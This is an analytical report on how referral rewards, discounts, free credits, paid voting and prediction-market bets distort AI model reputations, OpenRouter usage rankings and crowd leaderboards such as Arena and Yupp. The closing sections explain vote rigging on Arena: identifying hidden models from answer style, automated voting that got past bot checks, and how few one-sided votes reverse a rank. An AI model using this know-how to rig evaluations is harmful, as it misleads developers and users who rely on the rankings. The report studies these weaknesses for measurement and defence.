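Listeners who know about the reward partly correct for this. In an experiment in *Receiver responses to rewarded referrals* (Verlegh and colleagues, 2013), students imagined meeting a woman named Kim at a party who recommended her mobile phone company. They rated from one to seven how willing they would be to give her their email address for an introductory offer. When Kim raised the subject herself, their willingness fell from 4.4 to 2.0 if she said she would earn a $20 gift card. When the listener asked for advice, it fell only from 5.0 to 4.2. Students were also more likely to suspect Kim's motives when she was earning a reward.

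Another experiment varied how well the listener knew the adviser. Korean students imagined someone recommending an English-language school and rated the school from −5 to +5. In the two rewarded versions, participants learned that the adviser had received a shopping voucher, but the adviser admitted to being pleased about it in only one.

| Adviser | No reward | Reward, adviser silent about it | Reward, adviser admits it |
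|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Close friend | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The listeners trusted rewarded close friends unless the friends mentioned the money themselves. They distrusted rewarded acquaintances whether or not the acquaintances mentioned it. The difference between those two cases for acquaintances was small enough to be chance, so there is no good evidence that disclosing the reward made listeners trust them more or less.

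These were students reacting to invented conversations, but a survey of 164 members of a Korean research panel found a similar pattern in recommendations they had actually received. Rewards were associated with lower opinions of the product when the adviser was an acquaintance, but made no clear difference when the adviser was a close friend. The survey alone would be weak evidence, because companies with less appealing products may have more need to pay for referrals.

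Together, the two papers imply that rewards produce extra advice mainly for the people who trust it least. This limits the damage in conversation, where the adviser may mention the reward or the listener may know of the scheme. It offers less protection online, because a reader who does not recognise a referral link in a stranger's post as paid has no reason to discount the post, even though listeners most discounted unsolicited advice from people they barely knew.

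Who receives the reward also matters. In further experiments, Verlegh and colleagues found that sharing the reward between adviser and listener, or giving it to charity, removed most of the distrust of acquaintances. *Understanding the effectiveness of rewarding recipients on online referral behavior* (Dimoka, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments showing that people will make referrals when only the recipient gains, and that paying the referrer as well weakens their generous motive.

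A single referral reward can have lasting effects. *Referral Contagion* (Kar and Bublitz, 2026) describes work by the marketing researchers Rachel Gershon and Zhenling Jiang on the referrals that referred customers later make. Marketers already knew that referred customers tend to be more loyal. Some of that loyalty may be well founded, because people often know what will suit their friends. But when referred customers refer others, a maker's spending in one month can add to the recommendations people see long afterwards.

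### What to expect from AI companies' rewards

AI companies can use free access, gifts and referral rewards, and evidence from other markets suggests that these will have different effects. Credits for opening an account reach people before they have formed an opinion and don't require a review in return. Recipients may therefore feel little gratitude, and the credits probably mainly affect who tries the model and then talks about it.

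A guest pass lets a subscriber give a friend a free trial. If the subscriber earns nothing, the friend has little reason to distrust the recommendation and can test it for free. Such a pass seems the least likely of these rewards to mislead anyone about abilities that show up in a short trial. It could still increase the number of people praising a model.

An affiliate commission pays a writer or video creator for each customer who signs up through a link, which gives them a much stronger stake. The payments can continue as long as the link attracts customers, so the recipient has a reason to keep an old recommendation online after a better model appears. Ambassador programmes, in which a company gives enthusiasts credits, early access or public recognition, combine a stake with reciprocity, because an ambassador who publishes harsh criticism may both lose access and offend the giver. Companies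 also tend to choose ambassadors who already like the product, so ambassadors would praise it more than the average user does even if the gifts had no effect on their opinions.

None of the studies above gave people AI credits, so they don't measure how much free access adds to a user's rating of a model. To measure this directly, researchers could recruit developers who had never used a certain model and give each of them $50 of credits for a month. They would tell a randomly chosen third that the credits came from a university, and the rest that the model's maker had donated them. Half of the second group would also receive a referral link paying $20 for each new customer.

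At the end of the month, every participant would rate the model privately, and the researchers would then invite them all to post a public review. Because all three groups had the same free access, a higher private rating among those who thanked the maker for it would suggest reciprocity. Comparing the private ratings of people who posted with those of people who did not would show how far the public reviews misrepresented the whole group. Any difference between the people with a referral link and those who had received only the maker's credits would show the effect of having a stake.

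Participants could also compare the model's answers with a rival's in blind votes, which gratitude should not affect. If the groups still voted differently, the likely reason would be that some had used the model more and learned to judge it differently. A fourth group without credits would show how much the offer changed who tried the model.

If the ratings varied as much as Airbnb's, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a star. The credits for three such groups would cost $165,000 at list price. Fradkin and Holtz's best guess is that the Airbnb experiment cost around $250,000.

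## How discounts and free credits change usage rankings

A lower price can raise a model's usage ranking even if nobody's opinion of the model changes. OpenRouter published a detailed record of one such case in August 2026, after a promotion of two OpenAI models.

### The GPT-5.6 promotion

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-priced) and Luna (the cheapest). From 27 July to 14 August, Terra and Luna cost half the list price on OpenRouter. On 30 July OpenAI also cut the list prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, and kept those cuts when the promotion ended. The table shows what a million tokens of input cost on OpenRouter. It combines the list prices in OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) with the discounts and dates in OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*.

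| Dates | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 9–26 July | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| 27–29 July | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| 30 July–14 August | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| From 15 August | $2.00 | $0.20 |

OpenRouter compared average daily use during the promotion with the 19 days before it and the six days after it. Sol, which stayed at full price until 17 August, was the control, because a general rise in interest in GPT-5.6 should have increased its use too. Sol's tokens rose by only 11%, from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion a day, while Terra's rose 5.6-fold and Luna's 13.8-fold. The two discounted models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%.

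Sol is a useful but imperfect comparison. Anyone who switched from Sol to the cheaper Terra lowered Sol's figure and made the promotion look more effective than it was. All three models were also less than three weeks old when the promotion began. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats a model's first four weeks on OpenRouter as a launch period in which developers are still building it into their software. A cheap model may grow at a different pace from an expensive one during those weeks. But Sol's use jumped immediately when it received its own 50% discount on 17 August, which is strong evidence that the discounts had a large effect.

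Economists measure such effects by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. For large changes the calculation uses logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new use ÷ old use) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

For most of the promotion, Terra cost 40% of its original price and Luna cost 10%. Terra's usage rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and Luna's to 13.8 times, so their price elasticities were about 1.9 (ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5) and 1.1 (ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10). When elasticity is above 1, a price cut increases total spending. Spending on Terra rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level (5.6 × 0.4) and spending on Luna to about 1.4 times (13.8 × 0.1). These figures are approximate because the deeper discounts began only on the fourth day. Allowing for that raises Luna's elasticity to about 1.2 and barely changes Terra's.

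### Where the extra tokens came from

Terra and Luna's gain came disproportionately from OpenAI's other models. OpenRouter reports that about three quarters of the gain came from other companies, whose models lost 5.3 percentage points of token share, while OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. But competitors had about 93% of the tokens to begin with. If Terra and Luna had drawn on every other model in proportion to its size, about 94% of the gain would have come from competitors. OpenAI's other models lost nearly 30% of their share, while competitors lost less than 6% of theirs.

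A model's share can fall even if nobody stops using it, because shares always add up to 100% and new tokens for one model shrink the shares of all the others. During the promotion, competitors' models as a group processed slightly more tokens than before, although Anthropic's did not. Competitors might have grown faster without the promotion, but most of the extra tokens seem to have been new to OpenRouter.

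Most of the growth clearly came after OpenAI's list-price cuts, which accounted for most of Luna's fall in price. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) tracks the tokens that OpenAI's own servers process for OpenRouter's users. On the three days when only the half-price offer applied, they averaged about 262 billion tokens a day, slightly less than on the same weekdays a week earlier. The total then rose from 362 billion on 30 July, when OpenAI cut its list prices, to 838 billion the next day. The half-price offer may also have increased use of Terra and Luna, which had been so small that a doubling could have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's total.

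The list-price cuts also made news. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that they came only three weeks after the models' launch, whereas such cuts often take months. Some developers may have tried Luna because they had just read about it. If so, the elasticities overstate the response to price alone.

Some of the traffic that was new to OpenRouter may have moved there from OpenAI. The list-price cuts also applied elsewhere, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) confirms for Amazon's cloud service, but the extra 50% discount applied only through OpenRouter. A developer who already bought Luna directly from OpenAI could halve the bill by sending the same requests through OpenRouter. By Vantage's totals, Terra and Luna together handled roughly 0.7 trillion tokens a day during the promotion. OpenAI's own developer service handled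 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to Aubakirova and Midha, so a shift of less than a tenth of that traffic would account for the whole increase. OpenRouter cannot see what its customers buy elsewhere, so its data cannot show how much of the traffic came from OpenAI.

### Did the customers stay?

OpenRouter presents the promotion as having lasting effects. More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. About 32% of them used one of the models again in the six days afterwards, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Total daily tokens for the two models were 1.38 times the average during the promotion.

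Those figures also mean that about two thirds of the customers did not come back in those six days. In a post about the results, OpenRouter attributed the higher volume mostly to "a few whales" (very large accounts). The customers who stayed with Luna were still paying 80% less than its July price, so their staying is weak evidence of what they would do at that price.

Volume rose after the promotion even though the prices of both models had just doubled, so something other than price must have been pushing use up. Perhaps some large customers had finished building the models into their products. Similar growth may have been under way during the promotion, in which case OpenRouter's comparison overstates how much of the increase came from the discount.

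The true proportion of customers who stayed may be higher than 32%, because six days is too short to catch a customer who needs the model only twice a month. But OpenRouter also dropped "churned" accounts from the data without defining the term. If these include customers who left OpenRouter after the discount, that would make the true proportion lower.

OpenRouter's analysis would have given a different impression if it had covered a slightly longer period. In Vantage's daily series, OpenAI's share of OpenRouter's tokens averaged about 4.5% in the weeks before the promotion and stood near 10% on 20 August, the last day in the analysis. It was about 5% on 22 and 23 August, a weekend, when OpenAI's share tends to be lower. Even then, OpenAI's token count was more than double its July average, because OpenRouter as a whole had grown. The share was back at 13% by 27 August. It peaked at 25.5%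 in September and ended November at 4.9%, but OpenAI had released newer models by then, so these later swings are weak evidence about how the August discounts affected usage.

Even a successful promotion increases a model's use only for a short period. Zhang and colleagues studied weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that a leading model's share of revenue typically halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. The model's own successors pick up between a tenth and a third of the lost share, and most of the rest goes to newer models from rivals. Vantage's figures for 27 November show GPT-5.6 Luna at 108 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the platform's total, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna at 817 billion. A discount on Terra and Luna may therefore help OpenAI more by introducing developers to its models in general than by increasing the use of those two.

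### How strongly demand responds to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent estimates of demand. Models with open weights can run on many companies' servers, and each host sets its own price. The paper compares daily use of the same model across its hosts on OpenRouter, so differences in model quality cannot explain the results. Other estimates compare different models or come from the promotion itself.

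| Comparison | Extra use for a 1% lower price |
|---|---|
| Different models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05–0.07% |
| Different models and hosts together (Demirer and colleagues) | 0.55% |
| Hosts of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.1% |
| Luna before and during the promotion | 1.1–1.2% |
| Terra before and during the promotion | 1.9% |

The first two figures are low because better models tend to cost more. The comparison between hosts removes that problem, but its margin of error runs from about 0.7% to 1.5%. OpenRouter also automatically chooses a host for users who don't pick one, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from its routing rule rather than customers' decisions.

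Luna's response fits the estimate for hosts, but Terra's is well above it, which is surprising because two copies of the same model should be easier to swap than two different models. One likely reason is that the promotion was temporary. A developer with a million old documents to sort can do the job during the discounted weeks instead of in September, which moves those tokens from a later month into the promotion. Another likely reason is that the half-price offer existed on only one platform, so it could attract work from all the others. Terra also shared in the publicity for OpenAI's price cuts, whereas a small difference between two hosts' prices attracts little attention.

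OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer can do so by editing one line of text, and that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from the platform. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), which analysed OpenRouter's records under licence, found that the average account had used more than five models. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which serves more established firms, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of customers used only one model in a given month. Most of the others still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which the researchers interpret as a sign that firms were experimenting with the rest. The same discount would probably have changed usage less on Azure.

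OpenRouter's title refers to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it in total. For AI, this would mean that cheaper tokens increase total spending on computing. Spending on Terra and Luna did rise, but some of that money may have come from other models or platforms. Demirer and colleagues expect demand across the whole market to respond much less to price than demand for one host does, and conclude that the paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run. They leave open whether years of falling prices could have a larger effect as firms find new uses for AI.

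### Free launches and unnamed models

Some makers offer a model free at first. In late August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a quick and cheap model for programming. Demirer and colleagues attribute its early success to partnerships with coding apps and subsidised prices. It was free in Roo Code, a popular AI coding app, for example. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens. By mid-September it had processed 1.06 trillion tokens, compared with 343 billion for Claude Sonnet 4, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok Code Fast dominates OpenRouter* (2025). It had also ended a long period in which Anthropic's models led in programming.

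Yet Demirer and colleagues found no change in the use of the other leading models around the launch, and use of Claude Sonnet 4 kept growing at its earlier pace. The free model had mostly added tokens that nobody had been using before, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the ranking that programmers were leaving Claude for Grok. The totals don't show whether the added tokens came from people trying a coding assistant for the first time or from existing users who gave it longer jobs because it was free.

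Free access may not be the whole explanation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, another fast and inexpensive model, also added to total use without visibly displacing its rivals when it came out in February 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, came out later that month, its use rose by almost as much as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Cheap models may generally create new uses, while better models replace older models. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

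Grok's later decline does not prove that free access made it popular. Vantage recorded only about 48 billion tokens on xAI's servers for 27 November 2026, or roughly 0.1% of OpenRouter's total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the typical leading model loses 96% of its revenue share in its first year, so Grok's usage might have fallen sharply even if it had never been free. To separate the effect of the free period from this usual decline, researchers would need to look at the weeks just after each app began charging for Grok.

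Makers also test models on OpenRouter under false names before release, sometimes for free. In 2025 developers could use a free model called Optimus Alpha, which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The false name keeps a famous brand from influencing users, as in a blind vote, but they still know that the model is free. Heavy use therefore shows that developers find the model worth running at no charge, not that they would pay for it. Demirer and colleagues counted models under false names separately from the released versions, so tokens from the test did not add to GPT-4.1's total.

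Demirer and colleagues excluded free use where they could, but they warn of some error. If a coding app or the model's maker pays for a user's requests, the model is free to the user, but the requests look like ordinary paid use in OpenRouter's records.

### Tokens, spending and users

Rankings based on tokens favour cheap models, and free credits strengthen this bias. At list prices in late August 2026, a $50 credit bought 250 million input tokens of Luna but only 12.5 million of Sol, which by then cost $4 per million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026). If two makers charged these prices and each gave away $50 per developer, the one with the cheaper model would gain 20 times as many tokens.

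Token counts are also becoming a worse measure of work done. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model operates other software grew from almost nothing in early 2024 to about half of OpenRouter's tokens by April 2026. Programs that work this way repeatedly send the model the same instructions and files. Model makers charge very little for the repeated text, but it still adds to the token count.

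The GPT-5.6 promotion looks quite different depending on whether one counts tokens, spending or customers. When the discounts began, Luna's tokens rose nearly fourteenfold, but spending on it rose by only about 40%. When the promotion ended, two thirds of its customers left for at least six days, while Terra and Luna's combined tokens rose by 38%. Both prices had doubled, so if the balance between the two models stayed the same, spending on the pair rose to roughly 2.8 times its level during the promotion.

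Token counts, spending and active users often diverge. Borri and colleagues compared the weekly growth of all three across the whole platform and found that a single common trend explained 56.5% of the variation. The figure would be 100% if the three always moved together and about 33% if they were unrelated.

Ranks also differ depending on whether usage is measured by tokens or by spending. In Vantage's figures for 27 November 2026, DeepSeek's servers ranked first by tokens, with 16.7% of the total, but seventh by estimated spending, with 3.9%. Tencent's servers ranked second by tokens but were not in the top 15 by spending. OpenAI's servers ranked fifth by tokens and first by spending. These ranks are for the companies that run the servers, which aren't always the companies that made the models.

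OpenAI's first place is doubtful, because Vantage has the wrong prices for some OpenAI models. It lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $24 per million input tokens, but the actual price was $8, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If Vantage overstated all of OpenAI's prices threefold, OpenAI would be third and DeepSeek would still be seventh.

A ranking by spending also has to use the prices customers paid at the time. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) weights tokens by price but values past weeks at current rates. Applying that method to Luna after the promotion would count tokens from early July at $0.20 per million instead of $1.00, making the rise in spending look at least five times too large. List prices would also overstate spending during the promotion, because customers were paying half those prices.

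If prices are accurate, a discount inflates spending much less easily than token counts, because each price cut also reduces the amount spent per token. However, rankings by spending are biased towards expensive models and wealthy customers. A maker could also, in principle, inflate spending by buying its own model through OpenRouter and getting most of the money back. OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee on credits in 2025, so $1 million of artificial spending would have cost about $55,000 plus the cost of computing.

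Counting distinct users stops one large account from outweighing thousands of small ones, so a few heavy users could not have hidden the departures in August. But it gives someone who tries a free model once the same weight as a company that depends on it, and giveaways and referral rewards attract many one-time users.

### Is a low price part of a model's value?

A defender of token rankings could reply that developers choose models partly on price. Few developers need the most capable model for every job. If Luna sorts customer emails well enough and costs a tenth of what it did a month earlier, it is a better choice than it was, and its rank should rise. On this view, removing the effect of price would make the ranking less useful to people who pay for the models.

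Businesses do seem to be choosing cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The most advanced models' share of their use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. On OpenRouter, closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% of tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Use of those closed models still grew nearly fortyfold in that time, so developers were mainly adding cheaper models rather than abandoning expensive ones.

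This defence works well for lasting price cuts. OpenAI attributed the July cuts to more efficient computing, and the new prices applied to everyone who bought the models. It gave figures for two savings, a 20% fall in serving costs and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating text. Together these would cover a price cut of around 30%, not 80%, so other savings or a thinner profit margin must explain the rest. Axios also mentioned pressure from cheaper Chinese models. But a buyer benefits from a lower price whatever the reason, as long as it lasts.

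The defence is much weaker for a 19-day discount on one platform. Someone who read the ranking in mid-August and chose Terra for a year-long project would have paid twice the price that had made it popular. Such offers are also common enough to affect many places in the ranking. OpenRouter's *Discounted AI Model Prices* has listed 46 discounted models at once, and warns that promotions "start and end without notice".

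Discounts seem to matter less over longer periods. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models from rivals accounted for about four fifths of the revenue share that models lost as they aged, and price competition for almost none. The prices of closed models rarely changed during the study period, so the result may not hold if promotions like OpenAI's become routine. For now, a model's token share over many months is better evidence of its value to developers than its rank in any single week.

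## Rankings whose voters are paid or have bets on the result

Visitors to Arena can use expensive models for free, but they earn nothing for voting. Yupp, a rival site that ran from June 2025 to March 2026, paid people to compare models and ranked the models by their choices. People have also bet on which model will come first in Arena's ranking. A voter with a bet has a reason to favour one model, which can do much more damage to a ranking than the rushed voting that payment per comparison encourages.

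### Yupp

A Yupp user typed a question, saw answers from two AI models side by side, picked the better one and explained the choice. Yupp turned these choices into a public leaderboard called VIBE (Vibe Intelligence Benchmark) and sold the underlying data to AI companies. Nico reports in *Paid to use AI*, an issue of the startup newsletter Failory, that Yupp raised $33 million, signed up 1.3 million users and collected millions of choices a month. Yupp offered more than 500 models at launch and over 800 later.

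Each question normally cost 50 credits. After giving feedback, the user scratched a digital card and won up to 250 credits, with 1,000 credits nominally worth $1. If the average prize was 125 credits, the middle of that range, the user earned 7.5 cents per comparison after paying for the question. In Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, Amanda Caswell describes making $6 in about half an hour. Much of that was probably a joining bonus, which PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review* puts at 5,000 credits. Without the bonus, she would have had to win the top prize 30 times in a row to make $6.

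Better feedback earned more credits, according to Nico, but Yupp has no correct answer to check a preference against. Caswell noticed that she earned more when she chose more feedback options, which a user can tick without reading either answer.

Yupp limited each account to one withdrawal a day, three a week and six a month, with a maximum of $10 a day and $50 a month. Users needed at least 5,000 credits to withdraw, according to Tom's Guide, or 6,000, according to PaidFromSurveys and *train to earn*, an issue of the crypto newsletter Bankless. Some payment methods paid as little as 20 cents per 1,000 credits. PaidFromSurveys' reviewer reached the threshold but found the payout option unavailable, with no explanation.

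At 7.5 cents each, about 670 comparisons would reach the monthly cap. The cap limited what anyone could earn through one account, but it gave people who wanted more a reason to open a second. The referral programme, which Yupp offered to some users, was another reason to do so. After a newcomer asked one question and gave feedback, the newcomer received 2,500 credits and the person who invited them received 5,000. Anyone who managed to invite themselves under another name could collect $7.50 for one comparison, as much as they would earn from 100 ordinary ones.

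*The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), which includes advice on earning more, came out the day after Yupp's co-founder Pankaj Gupta announced the launch on 13 June 2025. Its author recommends 10 to 20 thoughtful comparisons a day, which would have helped the ranking, but other tips could make poor data look good. The author tells readers always to pick a winner, suggests comments such as "Model A demonstrated greater factual accuracy", and recommends inviting real friends or "well-maintained secondary accounts". The author also advises small, regular withdrawals, because forcing the volume looks artificial. The guide is evidence of what some users were willing to try, but it doesn't show how many did.

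Outsiders know little about how Yupp dealt with such behaviour, because the descriptions come from users. The guide's author believed that the system filtered out superficial activity. Another *Yupp.ai Review*, on the blogging site Steemit, reports that users had to be "responsible" over time before they could cash out, which Yupp did not define. Keeping a filter's rules secret makes it harder to evade, but prevents outsiders from judging how reliable the remaining votes are.

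Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, Gupta wrote that it was best to acknowledge early what was not working, and that investors would get the remaining money back. According to *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), the founders said that people were moving from chatbots to agents, which use software tools to carry out whole tasks, so crowd judgments of chat answers mattered less. Nico adds that AI companies increasingly wanted judgments from specialists.

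Bad votes are not among these explanations, although doubts about the votes would also have pushed AI companies towards specialists. Yupp could have measured the effect of payment by withholding rewards from a random group of users and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

### Careless votes and one-sided votes

An apathetic vote is one that somebody casts without reading or caring. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how such votes could affect Arena. They ranked 64 models using 55,000 votes that Arena had released, and treated that ranking as correct. They replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones and tracked three of the models. With 10% random votes, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed at 21st.

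A simple calculation helps to explain this result. Suppose that a fraction r of votes are coin flips, and that careful voters prefer model A to model B with probability p. Then:

A's observed win rate = (1 − r)p + r/2

If model A has a 100-point lead over model B, it wins 64% of their matchups. If a fifth of the votes are coin flips, A wins 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.1 = 61.2% of the time, and its lead shrinks to about 79 points. If that fifth all goes to B instead, A wins only 0.8 × 0.64 = 51.2% of the time, and its lead shrinks to about 8 points.

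| Share of bad votes | A's lead if they are coin flips | A's lead if they all go to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 76 |
| 10% | 90 | 53 |
| 20% | 79 | 8 |
| 30% | 69 | −36 |

Random votes narrow the gap between two models and reverse it only by chance, but votes that all favor the lower-ranked model can reverse it. Arena's 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November would have closed if 7% of the votes between those two models had been fake votes for the tenth.

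Compression still makes close models harder to tell apart. If a fifth of the votes are random, a site needs about 56% more votes to distinguish those models equally well. Random votes also shrink large gaps by a larger percentage than small ones. At that share, a 400-point lead falls to 272. A strong model that has mostly faced weak opponents can therefore lose more points than one that has faced its equals.

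Chance probably explains most of the changes in rank that Zhao and colleagues found. One model rose five places and another fell five, which looks more like noise than a consistent bias. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the votes, so each score depended on relatively few comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also report a single result for each share of random votes, not a range over repeated draws.

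Careless voting can favour some models over others even when no voter means to favour a company. Voters who glance at two answers and pick the longer or better-looking one help whichever models produce such answers. Always clicking on the left, by contrast, helps no particular model, as long as the site places models at random.

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer wrongly claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge concludes that voters favor answers that seem right over answers that are correct. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the 52% figure doesn't distinguish voters who didn't read the answers from those who read them and had different tastes.

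### Why careless votes are hard to find

Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many of Arena's votes are apathetic, because a random vote looks much like an honest one. They asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Even with clear instructions and unlimited time, the students often agreed little more than chance would predict. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement. A site that deleted every vote against the majority would therefore delete many honest opinions.

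Careless users may be easier to identify than careless votes. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's ranking with other users' rankings. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) builds a similar idea into the Bradley-Terry model by estimating each rater's reliability. Neither approach can reveal much about a visitor who votes once. Zhao and colleagues also suggest asking for written reasons, but Yupp already did, and users could have met that requirement without any thought by using the guide's ready-made comments.

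Their paper was an early one, and later work suggests that random votes do less harm to rankings. In the simulations of *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), a ranking of ten items stayed close to the best achievable when 30% of the outcomes were random. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses real judgments of 10,461 comparisons among six models, each with two ratings from crowd workers and two from experts. The two groups reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of the comparisons but produced the same ranking of the models.

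Six or ten competitors are usually easier to rank than the leaders on Arena, where dozens of votes can matter. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing very few votes could change which model ranks first. The researchers looked for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case that ordinary carelessness is unlikely to produce. It is more relevant to deliberate attempts to change a rank.

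### Betting on first place

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Polymarket had a contract on Arena's top model by January 2025, when traders gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of leading at the end of the month (Mousterou, 2025). Castle, a company that sells bot detection, warns in *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that such contracts give traders a reason to fake votes.

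From August 2025 to October 2026, Polymarket's monthly contracts on the top AI company drew about $202 million in trading, and Kalshi's on the top model drew about $12 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). DeFi Rate advertises the exchanges' sign-up offers, but it took the figures from the exchanges' own data feeds. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and was down to $4.2 million in October 2026. The most a manipulator could win is far less than these totals, because they count a contract again each time it changes hands and because a large buyer drives up the price.

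Kalshi and Polymarket both settle their December 2026 contracts using Arena's text ranking with style control turned off. Style control adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, so without it, votes won by length or formatting count in full. Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December and pays out on the top-ranked model. Polymarket checks it at noon and pays out on the company that made the top-ranked model. If models tie for first place, both exchanges use the Arena score to break the tie.

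These rules affect how easily votes could change a payout. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, followed by two other Google models, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. A swing of a dozen points towards Argon would have changed the leading model, which bets on Kalshi depend on, but not the leading company, which bets on Polymarket depend on.

Since each exchange checks the ranking once, a false lead only has to last until that check. A smaller Polymarket contract was even more vulnerable to a brief rise because, according to Struct's *will any google gemini 3 model score at least 1600 on lmarena*, it would pay out if a Gemini 3 model reached 1600 at any point before the 2025 deadline. The contract attracted 327 traders and $80,000 in volume.

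### The rigging claim of early 2025

In early 2025, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to have made money on these markets by rigging votes on Arena. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. The user argued that others must be doing the same, especially companies like Google. An account in the name of a Google employee replied that Google did not do this.

Arena denied that the method could have worked. It said a Python script would not be enough to defeat its protections, and that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes. It also promised to release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. One commenter said the post was removed at Arena's request.

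There are good reasons to doubt both accounts. The poster was anonymous, and even if they won the bet, the same model might have come first without the votes. Commenters pointed out that Arena described its defences in general terms without saying that it had found and blocked these votes. Even if an attack failed in a later test, an earlier one could have succeeded.

A few months earlier, in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues had shown that votes could be cast automatically. Their program got past Arena's bot checks and submitted votes on 100 questions, choosing a tie each time to avoid helping any model. Arena may still have discarded these votes before calculating its ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) describes work with Arena's developers to make rigging more expensive, including adding a login.

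The claim that someone rigged Arena for profit remains unproven. To settle it, Arena would have to identify the poster's votes in its records, check whether it had counted them, and recalculate the payout-day ranking without them.

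## Coordinated voting on blind comparison leaderboards

Vote rigging means casting votes to move a chosen model's rank rather than to report a preference. Both the company that made the model and traders who have bet on it have a reason to do this. On Arena, a rigger first has to work out which unnamed answer came from that model.

### What hidden names protect

Hiding the models' names keeps honest voters from favouring a famous company, and it also slows down dishonest voters. Arena chooses the two models in each battle (its word for a comparison) largely at random, and in early 2025 it offered more than 190 models. Min, Pang and colleagues calculated in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that any one model therefore appeared in only about 1% of battles. Someone who wanted to vote for one model would have had to go through about a hundred battles for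 each useful vote.

The protection is only partial, because voters write the questions and can compare the vocabulary, length and formatting of the answers with what they know of each model. Arena discards votes in which an answer reveals the model's name, but it can't remove a model's style without changing the answer voters are meant to judge.

Software can recognise these habits fairly well. Huang et al. studied 22 models, using questions selected to bring out their differences, and in most cases could tell a given model's answers from the others' with more than 95% accuracy. Min et al. trained a program to identify which of 25 models wrote an answer. It was right for 91% of the 360 answers they collected from three models on the live site.

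Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used ordinary questions from past Arena votes, which makes it harder to identify the models. They identified most models with downloadable weights correctly more than 80% of the time, but OpenAI's closed models only 40–50% of the time, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

A program that a rigger uses to detect a target model with 95% accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it flags a battle. In Huang et al.'s simulation, a given model took part in about 1.6% of battles, so a program that wrongly flagged 5% of the other battles would raise more than three false alarms for every battle it correctly found. Votes cast on false alarms do nothing for the target and give the site more suspicious behaviour to examine. A model's maker would probably make fewer such mistakes than an outsider, because it knows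 how it trained the model.

### How many votes it takes

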